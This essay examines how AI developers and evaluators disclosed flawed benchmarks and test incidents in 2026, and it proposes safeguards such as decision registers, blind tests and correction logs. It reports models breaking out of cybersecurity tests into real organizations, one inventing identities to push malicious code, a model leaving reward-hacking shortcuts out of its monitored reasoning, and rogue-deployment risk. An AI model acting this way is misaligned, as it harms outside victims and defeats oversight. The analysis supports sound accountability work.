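By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months. To find out whether the models or the test was responsible, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported that at least 82 of these tasks (59.4 percent) had serious flaws. In most of the 82, the tests required something that the task description didn't mention. For example,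 one task's tests required a function with a particular name, so a model that solved the problem with a differently named function failed.

Those 82 tasks make up 16.4 percent of the benchmark. A model that failed all of them and solved everything else would score 83.6 percent, so the best models seemed to have little room to improve their scores.

But models had also passed tasks that they should have failed. OpenAI's later model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of these, the tests required a setting that the description left out, and the model's written reasoning mentioned roughly which version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task in the benchmark. All three could reproduce the official fix or exact details of the description for some tasks, which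 suggests that they had seen those tasks in training.

The strict tests lowered scores and the contamination raised them, both by unknown amounts. OpenAI published no corrected scores. On February 23, 2026, it announced that it had stopped reporting results on the benchmark, urged other developers to stop too, and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

OpenAI disclosed the problems eighteen months after it published the test. It did not say when it first suspected contamination, so outsiders cannot tell how long it had known. Still, it made two unflattering admissions, that flaws had survived its own review and that its own model had seen some of the answers.

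### The recommended replacement

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro after less than five months. Before recommending it, the company had tested it for contamination and found less than in the previous benchmark. It didn't audit the grading until later, although bad grading was one of the two problems with the previous benchmark.

*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post by an outsider on the forum LessWrong, had already reported that between 15 and 24 percent of the benchmark's tasks were unsolvable. The wording suggests that the author wrote the post the day after OpenAI's recommendation. The author had warned the benchmark's maintainers but received no reply.

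OpenAI's own audit covered the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 of them. After AI agents examined the flagged tasks, a researcher made the final decision on each and judged 200 of them broken. Software engineers, with five reviewing each task, counted 249 broken tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken and retracted the recommendation. The retraction appeared on July 8, the same week OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 Sol model, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*.

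By then, the best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. That score is suspicious, because if 200 tasks were broken, only 72.6 percent were sound, and the best model must have passed some of the broken ones. Some had tests so lax that an incomplete fix could pass, but by the agents' count these made up just 4.1 percent of the benchmark. The model must therefore have passed at least 26 or so tasks with other flaws, perhaps by guessing what the tests checked for or by finding the answers somewhere.

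The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reported that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after discovering that some models copied solutions from the software projects' histories. A ranking company and a forum user had therefore publicized or acted on serious problems before OpenAI did. Neither needed access to a developer's private records, whereas defendants in forensic science cases often had to go to court to see comparable evidence.

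### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI introduced in November 2024. AI companies cite their scores on it as a sign of progress. Epoch keeps nearly all the problems secret so that they don't end up in training data, but this also prevents outsiders from checking the answers.

On May 11, 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the benchmark's problems. Earlier estimates had put the share of faulty problems at roughly 5 to 10 percent. Epoch thought most of the flags were right but had not finished checking them by hand. It warned people about the scores before it had corrected ones to publish.

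The corrected version came out a month later, on June 12. Epoch had corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, or 42 percent in total. The error rate in the most difficult group was similar to the rest, with 19 faulty problems out of 50. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists the number of changes in each group and links to the old version, so readers can tell which version a score came from.

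A wrong answer key usually lowers every model's score. Suppose one model can solve 60 percent of the problems and another 45 percent, but a third of the official answers are wrong. If the errors are spread evenly, the models will score 40 and 30 percent. Correcting the answers raises both scores and leaves the better model ahead. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reported roughly this result for FrontierMath, with higher scores and broadly similar rankings.

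A customer who used the old scores to choose between two models would probably have made the same choice with the new ones. The errors mattered more to anyone who wanted to know how capable the models were in absolute terms. Thresholds in safety frameworks depend on such measurements, although FrontierMath does not test dangerous abilities.

Epoch discloses that OpenAI funded the development of FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of the problems. The correction raised OpenAI's scores along with everyone else's, so we would expect candor here even if evaluators bury flaws to please the companies that pay them. Epoch showed that it was willing to embarrass itself, but its handling of an error that had inflated OpenAI's scores would be a better test of its independence.

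The two audits also suggest an innocent reason why so many flaws were found in 2026. Checking a hard mathematics problem or a coding task used to take an expert hours, and OpenAI noted that AI models had only recently become good enough to do much of this work. Epoch and OpenAI probably did not know in 2024 how bad their tests were.

### A penalty on written reasoning

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehavior. These signs include reward hacking, which is when a model gets a good grade through a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. Reading the reasoning is a kind of evaluation, and it works only if the reasoning tends to include the shortcuts a model takes.

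Google described how a developer can damage this evaluation by accident. In a small training run, a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. The model could then reduce its penalty by leaving shortcuts out of its reasoning, even if it kept taking them.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that the share of the model's shortcuts that went unmentioned rose from 11.2 percent at the start of the run to 36.4 percent by the end. Google published the report in October 2026 alongside a new model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduced that model's safety measures.

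Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts early in training and left 112 of them out of its written reasoning. Signs of shortcuts in its answers rose by 26 percent over the run. If the shortcuts themselves rose by as much, it took 1,260 by the end and left out about 459, so the number it mentioned fell from 888 to about 801. Someone who counted only the shortcuts in the written reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking when it had grown by about a quarter.

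Google also looked at a similar run in which the process that set the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning. In that run, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This makes it more likely that the penalty caused the change in the other run, though two training runs are not much evidence.

The disclosure was unflattering, but it did Google little harm because the run was not part of any model it had released, so no past decision depended on it. The same mistake in the training of a released model would be harder to admit, because it would cast doubt on every check in which someone had read the model's reasoning and found nothing wrong.

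### Cybersecurity tests with an open connection

Before releasing a model, developers test how well it can break into computer systems, and several use tests from a company called Irregular. In some of these tests, the instructions described a closed simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left the connection open. In one scenario, the invented company that the model was supposed to attack shared its name with a real website. Models from four developers got into the systems of real organizations.

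The earliest incidents that Anthropic found took place in April 2026, and nobody noticed them for about three months. On July 21, OpenAI announced that its models had escaped from a different test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched its own past tests for similar incidents. It began the search on July 23, halted all its cybersecurity tests that day, and had identified three incidents by July 24. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that the incidents involved six of the 141,006 test runs reviewed.

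Anthropic later searched 481 million transcripts, bringing the total to four cases, all in tests from the same partner, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. METR (2026), an outside evaluator for several developers, said at the end of August that a first scan of its own tests had found no such incidents.

Anthropic found the first three incidents within a day of starting to look, much as the Colorado laboratory found dozens of faulty cases within days of an intern asking about one. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular over whether the tests had internet access. It conceded that either company could have caught the mistake by checking the connections beforehand or reading the test records more thoroughly. Each may have assumed that the other had checked, as judges and hospital managers did with Motherisk's hair tests.

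Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* gives other reasons the break-ins were hard to notice. Records of a hacking test are full of activity that would look alarming anywhere else, so a real break-in does not stand out. The incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of the company's advanced simulations. Irregular also usually runs thousands of simulations and returns the results within 48 to 72 hours.

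The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, caught a related problem much sooner. It had deliberately given models internet access, but some went beyond the systems they were allowed to attack. Security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on July 28, three days after the test began, and the institute contained the activity within about an hour. This suggests that better monitoring could have shortened the three months, even if hacking tests are hard to monitor.

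The open connection probably had little effect on the scores, because models broke into systems in only six of 141,006 runs. Other models, however, could have used the connection to look things up without breaking into anything. Most of the harm fell on the organizations whose systems the models entered, and they had never relied on the tests.

### One fault, four companies

The episode is a small version of the experiment with 200 laboratories, because four companies learned of the same fault at almost the same time. Irregular told reporters that it had notified all the developers by late July. OpenAI (2026) gave the date Irregular notified it. Meta confirmed its case on August 5, according to *从OpenAI到Meta的连续“失控”* (2026), from the Chinese business news site Huxiu. The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026) and other press reports made Google's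 case public.

| Developer | How it learned of the fault | Public disclosure | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its own search, July 23–24 | July 30 | About a week |
| OpenAI | Notice from Irregular, July 29 | August 4 | 6 days |
| Meta | Notice from Irregular, late July | August 5 | About a week |
| Google | Notice from Irregular, late July | September 18 | About 7 weeks |

The number of victims does not explain the differences, since Anthropic and Google each had three organizations to notify, yet Google took about seven times as long to go public. Google confirmed the break-ins in a statement after The Wall Street Journal broke the story. It said it had made sure the three organizations knew, but anyone else who relied on its cybersecurity tests had to wait until the Journal reported the break-ins.

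Anthropic's disclosure should also have made it easier for the others to admit the fault. A Meta spokesperson could say that its problem was identical to the one Anthropic had described the week before. If admitting a fault gets easier as more competitors do it, Google had the easiest decision of the four by August, because the other three had already admitted the same fault. Perhaps it saw no benefit in joining them, or wanted to finish investigating first. Four companies are too few to show which explanation is right, and no public record shows how Google decided.

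Irregular held back its report until its customers had commented publicly, and said it did so out of respect for their processes. An evaluator that depends on a few large customers has a reason to let them speak first, though it may also owe them confidentiality. Irregular had already fixed the fault, so the delay did not leave it in place. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported that by early August the company had cut off internet access for all the models it tested.

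Anthropic's explanation of the incidents changed. On July 30, it described them as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, which is a failure to make the model behave as its developer intends. An operational failure is less damaging to admit, because a company can fix a connection more easily than a model's behavior. But in a later update, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said the incidents also reflected two alignment problems. It now thought its models had reasoned their way to convenient conclusions and had been willing to take harmful actions.

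Like Anthropic, the FBI started with the narrower diagnosis after it matched Brandon Mayfield to the wrong fingerprint, and an inspector general had to press for a broader one. Anthropic broadened its diagnosis within weeks. It had also published enough detail in July for readers to question its first diagnosis, including the fact that one model had continued after recognizing that its target was real.

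### Flattering and damaging corrections

A developer gains when someone corrects a test that scored its models too low. The corrected FrontierMath scores made every model look better at mathematics, and the SWE-bench audits suggested that models could write more working code than their scores indicated.

Correcting a flawed test of dangerous abilities can reveal that a developer released a model with too few safeguards. For example, a developer might test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, get a low score, and release the model with light safeguards. If it discovered a year later that the grader had been rejecting correct answers, admitting the error might mean admitting that the release broke the company's own safety framework. Regulators and customers would want to know what the model had helped people do since its release.

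Both corrections would fix the same technical flaw, a grader that was too strict, and they differ only in what people had used the score to decide. One benchmark can serve both purposes. Developers advertised their SWE-bench Verified scores, but OpenAI also tracked coding ability as a possible source of risk.

A hypothetical developer promises extra safeguards for any model that scores at least 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified. Its model passes 375 of the 500 tasks, or 75 percent, so the developer releases it without the safeguards. If the model failed all 82 of the flawed tasks, it passed 375 of the other 418, or 90 percent, which is above the threshold. But if it passed 30 of those only because it remembered the answers, its real score was about 83 percent, which is below the threshold. The developer could not tell whether the model met the threshold without testing it again.

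In July, OpenAI warned that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases, a developer's arguments that a model is safe enough to release. It said that such results inform its own decisions about safety and deployment, but it did not name any past decision that it had reopened because of either SWE-bench audit. There may have been nothing to reopen, since developers generally base these decisions on several tests and on expert judgment. A look-back review, a systematic check of past decisions that used the flawed evaluation, could have shown whether any needed reopening.

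No developer admitted in the disclosures described above that a danger test had missed an ability and that it had released a model with too few safeguards as a result. METR's outside criticism of one of Anthropic's risk reports came closest to such a correction. The disclosures about contamination and the cybersecurity tests embarrassed the companies, so developers do publish some bad news. But the contamination affected three rival companies at once and left none of them looking much worse than the others. The cybersecurity incidents had outside victims, who might have discovered the break-ins themselves.

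These episodes could lack damaging corrections even if no one is burying flaws. Developers may have left a large enough safety margin that an error in one test made no difference, or they may have replaced a weak test before it affected a release. A company that finds a flaw in an old danger test may also see no point in rechecking a model it has since replaced with a more capable one that already has stronger safeguards.

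Developers may also have looked less hard for these flaws. OpenAI wanted to know why scores had stopped rising, so its engineers reviewed the 138 tasks that its model often failed. They did not review the other 362, where lax tests might have let bad code pass, although the search for contamination covered the whole benchmark. Disappointing scores on a coding test give a developer a reason to suspect the test. A low score on a test of weapons knowledge is a relief, and a busy team can easily accept it without checking the test, so a flaw could survive without anyone hiding it.

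Rechecking old models is practical, at least for some tests. Epoch scored a selection of existing models on the corrected version of FrontierMath soon after releasing it. A developer could do the same with a danger test, as long as it had kept the old model and recorded which version of the test it used. If it had published the model's weights, outsiders with access to the corrected test could recheck the model themselves.

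## What outside evaluators of AI are free to publish

Anyone can test a released AI model by paying to use it, but only the developer can show an outsider its unreleased models, its internal records and its models' unedited reasoning. In return, the developer can set conditions on what the outsider may publish. METR, a nonprofit, describes these conditions in its reports. The conditions have changed a good deal since 2023.

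### Who grants access and who pays

METR lists 15 model evaluations that it published between March 2023 and September 2026. It did 12 of them in partnership with the developer. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models whose weights anyone can download.

Developers do not pay METR for this work. METR says that it is funded mainly by donations, gets a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office, and refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. It does accept large numbers of free tokens, the units of text that developers charge for. METR also uses these tokens for its research and engineering, so a company that withdrew them would set back that work as well as METR's evaluations.

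A crime laboratory that works for the police depends on them for money, cases and evidence, whereas METR mainly needs access from AI developers. METR doesn't lose a fee when it criticizes a developer, and a reputation for candor probably helps it with donors. It also writes for the public, while a crime laboratory reports to its customer. But METR has less bargaining power in one respect, because a developer can usually release a model without it, while the police need laboratory results to bring many of their cases.

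METR's confidentiality rules also limit what its staff can say. As METR described them in February 2026, only the researchers working on an unreleased model know whose it is, and they refer to it by a codename. Staff may comment on a developer only on the basis of public information. Outside official communications, they should avoid sweeping statements, such as that no company is close to some ability. These rules protect secrets that developers would not otherwise share. But few colleagues can question an evaluation while it is under way, and a researcher who found the official report too gentle could not easily explain why in public.

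### Silent exits and missing details

METR's first evaluations, of GPT-4 and Claude, were informal pilots under nondisclosure agreements. METR had no right to tell outsiders what it found.

In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI agreed to looser terms. They gave METR access to their most capable internal models and told it how they used and monitored AI. METR was assessing whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment," a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It wrote a private report for each company and could disclose a company's nonpublic information only with that company's approval. METR's public report on all four companies, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, came out in May. It concluded that agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them very robust against attempts to stop them.

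The companies had no right to approve the public report. They received a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. But any company could have left without an announcement if it had not yet approved the release of any nonpublic information.

Suppose six companies join a project like this and the two with serious problems leave. The public report then covers only the four without serious problems, and readers cannot tell the two that left from companies that never took part. Dye's explanation of why managers can withhold bad news relied on the same kind of uncertainty. The four companies named in METR's report stayed, and it may be that no others left, but the terms would have let a fifth company leave quietly.

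Companies could also redact or anonymize their nonpublic information. METR noted a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. Some interesting details that supported its main claims were removed without a note.

METR acknowledged that its need for good relationships with developers affected its decisions. That need was one reason for offering the silent exit, and it made METR slower to challenge redactions. METR also sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

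Cutting a weak, marginal claim is ordinary editing, but an evaluator might go further and demand stronger evidence for criticism than for praise. If it published criticism only when it was 90 percent sure but praise when it was 70 percent sure, every sentence could be defensible and the overall picture would still be too favorable. METR stood by its conclusions, and readers know about these pressures only because METR described them.

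### A veto that nobody used

In some of its 2026 work, METR still gave the developer more control. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of a risk report from August. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any of it, but it redacted nothing. After hearing from the company, METR made small changes to the wording and methodology but did not change its conclusions.

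This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the public would never have seen a review that the company vetoed. The reviewers also had fewer secrets to reveal, because they had seen only Anthropic's internal version of the risk report and lacked the deeper access METR later received.

An evaluator can show readers how its review changed. In May, METR (2026) published two versions of its review of Anthropic's February risk report, one from before the company's planned revisions and one that took them into account. An appendix explained the differences. METR promised another update if the final revisions materially affected its opinion.

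### Evaluators inside the company

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The company said it could not simply publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of the information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see this information and publish evidence and conclusions about the risks. Anthropic also said evaluators should not own shares in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally.

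Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and workspace. It cannot veto their conclusions, as Boero reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed embedding evaluators in September, and critics had already objected. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argued that METR had too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it had. METR had acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges thought an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Giving up the veto answers part of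 this objection, but the social ties remain, and six people can examine only a fraction of what a large AI company does.

An outside evaluator can lead a company to discover a problem before the evaluator publishes anything. In August, while Anthropic was collecting records of its cybersecurity tests for METR, it noticed a set that its July search had missed. Those records included a fourth break-in, carried out by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The break-in had gone unnoticed for about seven months, and Anthropic might not have looked again so soon if it hadn't had to hand over the files.

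### What METR saw and could not show

In its most detailed look inside Anthropic, METR studied how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. The work ran from August 12 to October 29 and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed Anthropic employees about fifteen times and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI.

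METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a speedup near 1.3 times or 3 times.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. A score that combines many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other ways of analyzing the same scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. The evidence METR could publish does little to narrow this range. METR had also seen intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

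METR secured the right to tell readers whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. In May, by contrast, readers had learned about a redaction only if METR considered it important enough to mention.

Anthropic also limited the assessment in another way. Bot Mutiny reports that, partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached a conclusion. An evaluator can at least say which way redacted evidence points, but it can't do that for evidence it never received.

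METR disclosed that one member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without this conflict of interest checked that person's work. METR also noted that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies.

METR criticized Anthropic's public account of how much AI had sped up its research. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that the speedup was significant but said it was less than a factor of two. The private version was less definite, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). It gave a central estimate just under two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative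 than "less than two."

The public wording accurately summarized Anthropic's best guess, but it understated how close that guess was to two and hid the company's doubt about whether the factor was above or below two. With uncertainty this wide, the difference between 1.97 and 2 is meaningless. A reader of the public report could reasonably have thought the factor was well below two.

In METR's companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models as of July 15 were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The evaluators had read the private report, and someone with only the public version would have struggled to make the same criticism.

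METR has criticized OpenAI as well as Anthropic. METR and another group, Redwood Research, spent three weeks inside OpenAI and reported vulnerabilities in the system that monitors its internal AI agents. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this. METR depends on developers for access and can evidently still publish findings they don't welcome, though outsiders cannot tell how many others it has softened or dropped.

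### The argument over redactions

Anthropic said its redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. The redactions protect its business, but there is also a safety argument for them. If AI is already advancing dangerously fast, publishing how one company sped up its research could make the problem worse. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

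Redaction can also make access possible, because a company that had to publish everything it showed an evaluator would show the evaluator much less. METR saw test scores for unreleased models and could ask researchers what the numbers meant, which no outsider working from public documents could have done. Without that access, readers might not have had METR's estimate or its correction to the August report.

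In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, an essay written in a personal capacity, Ajeya Cotra (2026) of METR argued that evaluators should publish more. Cotra wrote that nobody has a settled method of measuring the risk that humans will lose control of AI, so an evaluator's verdict depends on difficult scientific judgments that other scientists should be able to check. Publishing the evidence would also help competing developers learn from each other's safety work, and make it easier to spot an evaluator that was incompetent or too friendly to developers. Cotra accepted that some secrecy is unavoidable. METR's own report on the OpenAI break-in at Hugging Face described its methods but left out its prompts and code.

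Cotra's argument is strongest when the evidence is ambiguous. If the question is whether a test had an internet connection, a trustworthy evaluator can check and report the answer. But METR wrote that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. Brinsa notes that METR's team was not unanimous, and a reader who suspects that the minority was right has no way to find out.

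Because METR had told readers about the redactions, others could ask for the missing evidence. On November 27, Liam Byrne, chair of the British House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not provide the unredacted report (White, 2026). White also conceded that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify.

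Byrne (2026) answered the same day. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but said Anthropic could still show it to a parliamentary committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by December 11. Anthropic's stated concern is that competitors will learn its methods. Giving the committee a confidential copy could make a leak more likely, but it is a much smaller risk than publication.

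### When the evaluator makes the mistake

Outside evaluators also have to decide how to disclose their own failures. The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately left internet access on for one test, and Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Bot Mutiny reports that the model invented identities to pressure a maintainer of a real software project into approving malicious code.

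The institute published its first account on August 4, a week after its monitoring detected the activity. It said its investigations had found no evidence of real-world harm. It had routinely left internet access on during cybersecurity tests, and has since stopped. In October, it published a further investigation alongside Anthropic's, so readers could compare the evaluator's account with the developer's. Irregular, by contrast, had waited for its customers to comment before publishing its own report.

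The institute could share the blame with the model, which may have made the failure easier to admit. METR could not blame a model for two security problems of its own. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that let them run public AI models at METR's expense. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR disclosed both incidents on August 31, after an investigation led it to believe the attackers had reached no sensitive information. Developers trust METR with their secrets, so even a near miss could have made them more reluctant to grant access.

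A developer that dislikes what an evaluator publishes can decline the next test, even if it has no veto over publication. On September 9, five weeks after the UK institute's first account of the incident, Ruberry reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the institute for testing. The timing does not show that the incident was the reason, and White wrote in a December letter that the company looked forward to continuing its work with the institute.

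## Safeguards for AI labs and outside evaluators

A contract can protect an evaluator's right to publish, but somebody still has to find the flaw, work out which decisions relied on the test, and tell the people who made them. Crime laboratories and police forces were slow to do this, partly because they had not prepared for it. AI developers and outside evaluators can prepare with little effort while few decisions depend on a test and nobody has a flaw to hide.

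### Before anyone relies on the test

Annie Dookhan confessed in August 2012, but Massachusetts prosecutors did not finish listing her cases until May 2016. Danish police could not work out which cases their phone-data fault had affected, so they had to check all of them. A developer can avoid this problem by keeping a register of decisions based on test scores. Each entry would record the test version, the model, the score, the outsiders who received it, and what the developer decided because of it, such as which safeguards to leave out. The version matters because developers often rewrite the benchmarks they borrow, so one company's version may have a flaw that another's lacks.

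An entry takes minutes to write when the decision is made and much longer to reconstruct years later. A compliance team could keep the register so that it doesn't depend on the people who built the test. Legal risk is a larger drawback than the time involved. A regulator or a plaintiff's lawyer would want a complete list of the decisions that relied on a faulty test, and some companies will prefer not to create one.

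Developers should also write down in advance how large a flaw must be to count as material. Melissa O'Meara already had her own record to defend when she judged that failed calibrations had no bearing on any case. For AI, a workable rule is that a flaw is material if, at its largest plausible size, it could move a past score across a threshold in the safety framework. The people who write the framework could draft the rule, and the company's board could approve it. The main drawback is that some reviews will find nothing wrong.

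The most serious decisions need a second, different method of evaluation. DNA testing eventually provided one for hair comparison. A developer that relies on a written biology test could also measure how much its model helps volunteers with a harmless laboratory task. Suppose, for illustration, that each method has a 20 percent chance of missing a dangerous ability. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss it only 4 percent of the time. If they share a faulty grader, both could miss it close to 20 percent of the time. The developer could run one method and an outside evaluator the other. Trials with volunteers are slow and expensive, so developers might save them for decisions they can't reverse, such as publishing a model's weights.

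A developer should also keep the raw data from its tests, including every answer and the grader's mark, along with a copy of the model. In Colorado, nobody can check some of Missy Woods's results because only her spreadsheets survive. Anthropic, by contrast, could search its old test runs for break-ins because it had kept the records. Storing text costs little, but protecting the archive costs more, because transcripts of a weapons test may contain dangerous instructions and an old model may still be worth stealing. The security team should control the archive so that the test's owner cannot delete anything.

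### While the test is in use

An AI developer can blind-test a grader much as Houston's laboratory tests its firearms examiners, by planting answers that experts know to be correct among those it grades. If the grader wrongly rejects 5 percent of correct answers, ten planted answers have a 40 percent chance of exposing at least one mistake, and 50 have a 92 percent chance. The developer can also check the whole evaluation by submitting a model that it knows has the ability being tested. A quality team or an outside evaluator should choose the planted items and keep them secret from the test's owner. These checks mainly take experts' time, to write convincing answers and replace any that leak.

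In Queensland, warnings about the DNA threshold kept going to the two managers responsible for it, or to an ethics unit that could not judge the science. Staff warnings should therefore go to someone other than the test's owner, who understands the test and can demand the raw data. The board's risk committee could handle them with a technical adviser from another team. It should also accept warnings from outsiders, since the person who reported unsolvable tasks in SWE-bench Pro got no reply from its maintainers. The adviser will have to spend time on some warnings that turn out to be mistaken.

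### After someone finds a flaw

The people who built a test should explain it, but someone else should decide whether a flaw is material. An inspector general had to widen the FBI's inquiry after the Mayfield error. Whoever decides needs the raw data and advice from a scientist who doesn't work for the test's owner. A company's chief risk officer could decide in most cases, and an outside evaluator could take over when the flaw implicates the company's leaders. Independent review takes longer because a newcomer has to learn how the test works.

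Massachusetts prosecutors dropped most of Dookhan's cases only after the high court set a deadline, though the court's demand for independent evidence may also have contributed. An AI developer could promise to send a short warning within a week of finding good evidence of a flaw, and a full notice once it knows which scores were wrong. Epoch similarly warned readers about FrontierMath a month before it had corrected scores. The compliance team could send both notices to everyone in the register. Early warnings will sometimes exaggerate a problem, and the company will then have to issue another correction.

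A look-back review has to cover enough old results to be informative. The FBI's first review after the Mayfield error covered 16 fingerprints. Even if those had been a random sample with no mistakes, the error rate could plausibly have been as high as 17 percent. A random sample of 174 with no mistakes would have lowered that limit to about 1.7 percent. People outside the test's team should pick the sample and check it. A larger sample takes more work to check, but the work is much easier if the developer has kept the raw data.

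Developers should also publish a correction log that lists each flaw, the scores it affected, and the date someone first suspected it. OpenAI left out that date when it disclosed contamination in SWE-bench Verified. The log should include checks that found nothing, because an empty log could otherwise mean that the test was sound or that nobody had looked. The team that publishes system cards could maintain it. A company that publishes an honest log may look worse than a rival that publishes none, so developers would find it easier to start at the same time.

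### Contracts with outside evaluators

An outside evaluator needs the right to correct its own published work without asking the developer for permission again. Otherwise a developer could approve a reassuring result and then block a correction to it. The developer could still ask for time to fix a security problem, but the contract should limit the delay.

METR's four-company project let companies withdraw without the public being told. An evaluator could prevent this by publishing the list of participants at the start. Some companies would then refuse to join, but readers could tell whether any that joined had later left.

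Contracts should also require the evaluator to publish the number and subject of any redactions. For example, the evaluator might note that the company removed nine passages, seven about computing power and two about test scores. Readers would then know what to ask for, as a British parliamentary committee did from METR's notes.

The main drawback of all three terms is that an evaluator may lose access, because a developer that dislikes the terms can hire a less demanding evaluator. Evaluators could reduce this risk by all adopting the same terms. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends standard contracts, partly to stop companies from shopping for favorable auditors, and arbitration for disputes over redactions.

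### Which safeguards have evidence

In the table below, "evidence" means someone has used the safeguard, or something close to it, and the results are known. "Analogy" means organizations failed without the safeguard, which makes the safeguard plausible but does not show that it works.

| Safeguard | Basis | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| Register of decisions | Analogy | Long delays where nobody had a list |
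| Written threshold for a material flaw | Analogy | People misjudged flaws in their own work |
| Second method | Evidence | DNA testing exposed false hair matches |
| Kept raw data | Evidence | Instrument files exposed Woods's deletions, and old records exposed AI break-ins |
| Blind tests | Evidence, mostly from one laboratory | Houston's firearms program |
| Staff warning channel | Analogy | Queensland's warnings went to the wrong people |
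| Independent decision-maker | Mixed evidence | An inspector general widened the Mayfield inquiry, but two retired judges missed the misconduct in the Farak cases |
| Deadlines | Evidence, from one court order | Prosecutors dropped most of Dookhan's cases |
| Look-back review | Evidence | The FBI found overstated hair testimony in 257 of 268 trials |
| Correction log | Analogy | Epoch's list shows that a log is practical, but nobody has measured its effect |
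| Contract terms | Mostly analogy | One committee used METR's notes about redactions |

Nearly all the evidence comes from forensic science, and most of it is about finding or fixing flaws. None of it shows that a safeguard makes an organization more willing to admit a flaw that only insiders know about. The cost model is the best available guide to that question.

### How the safeguards change the choice

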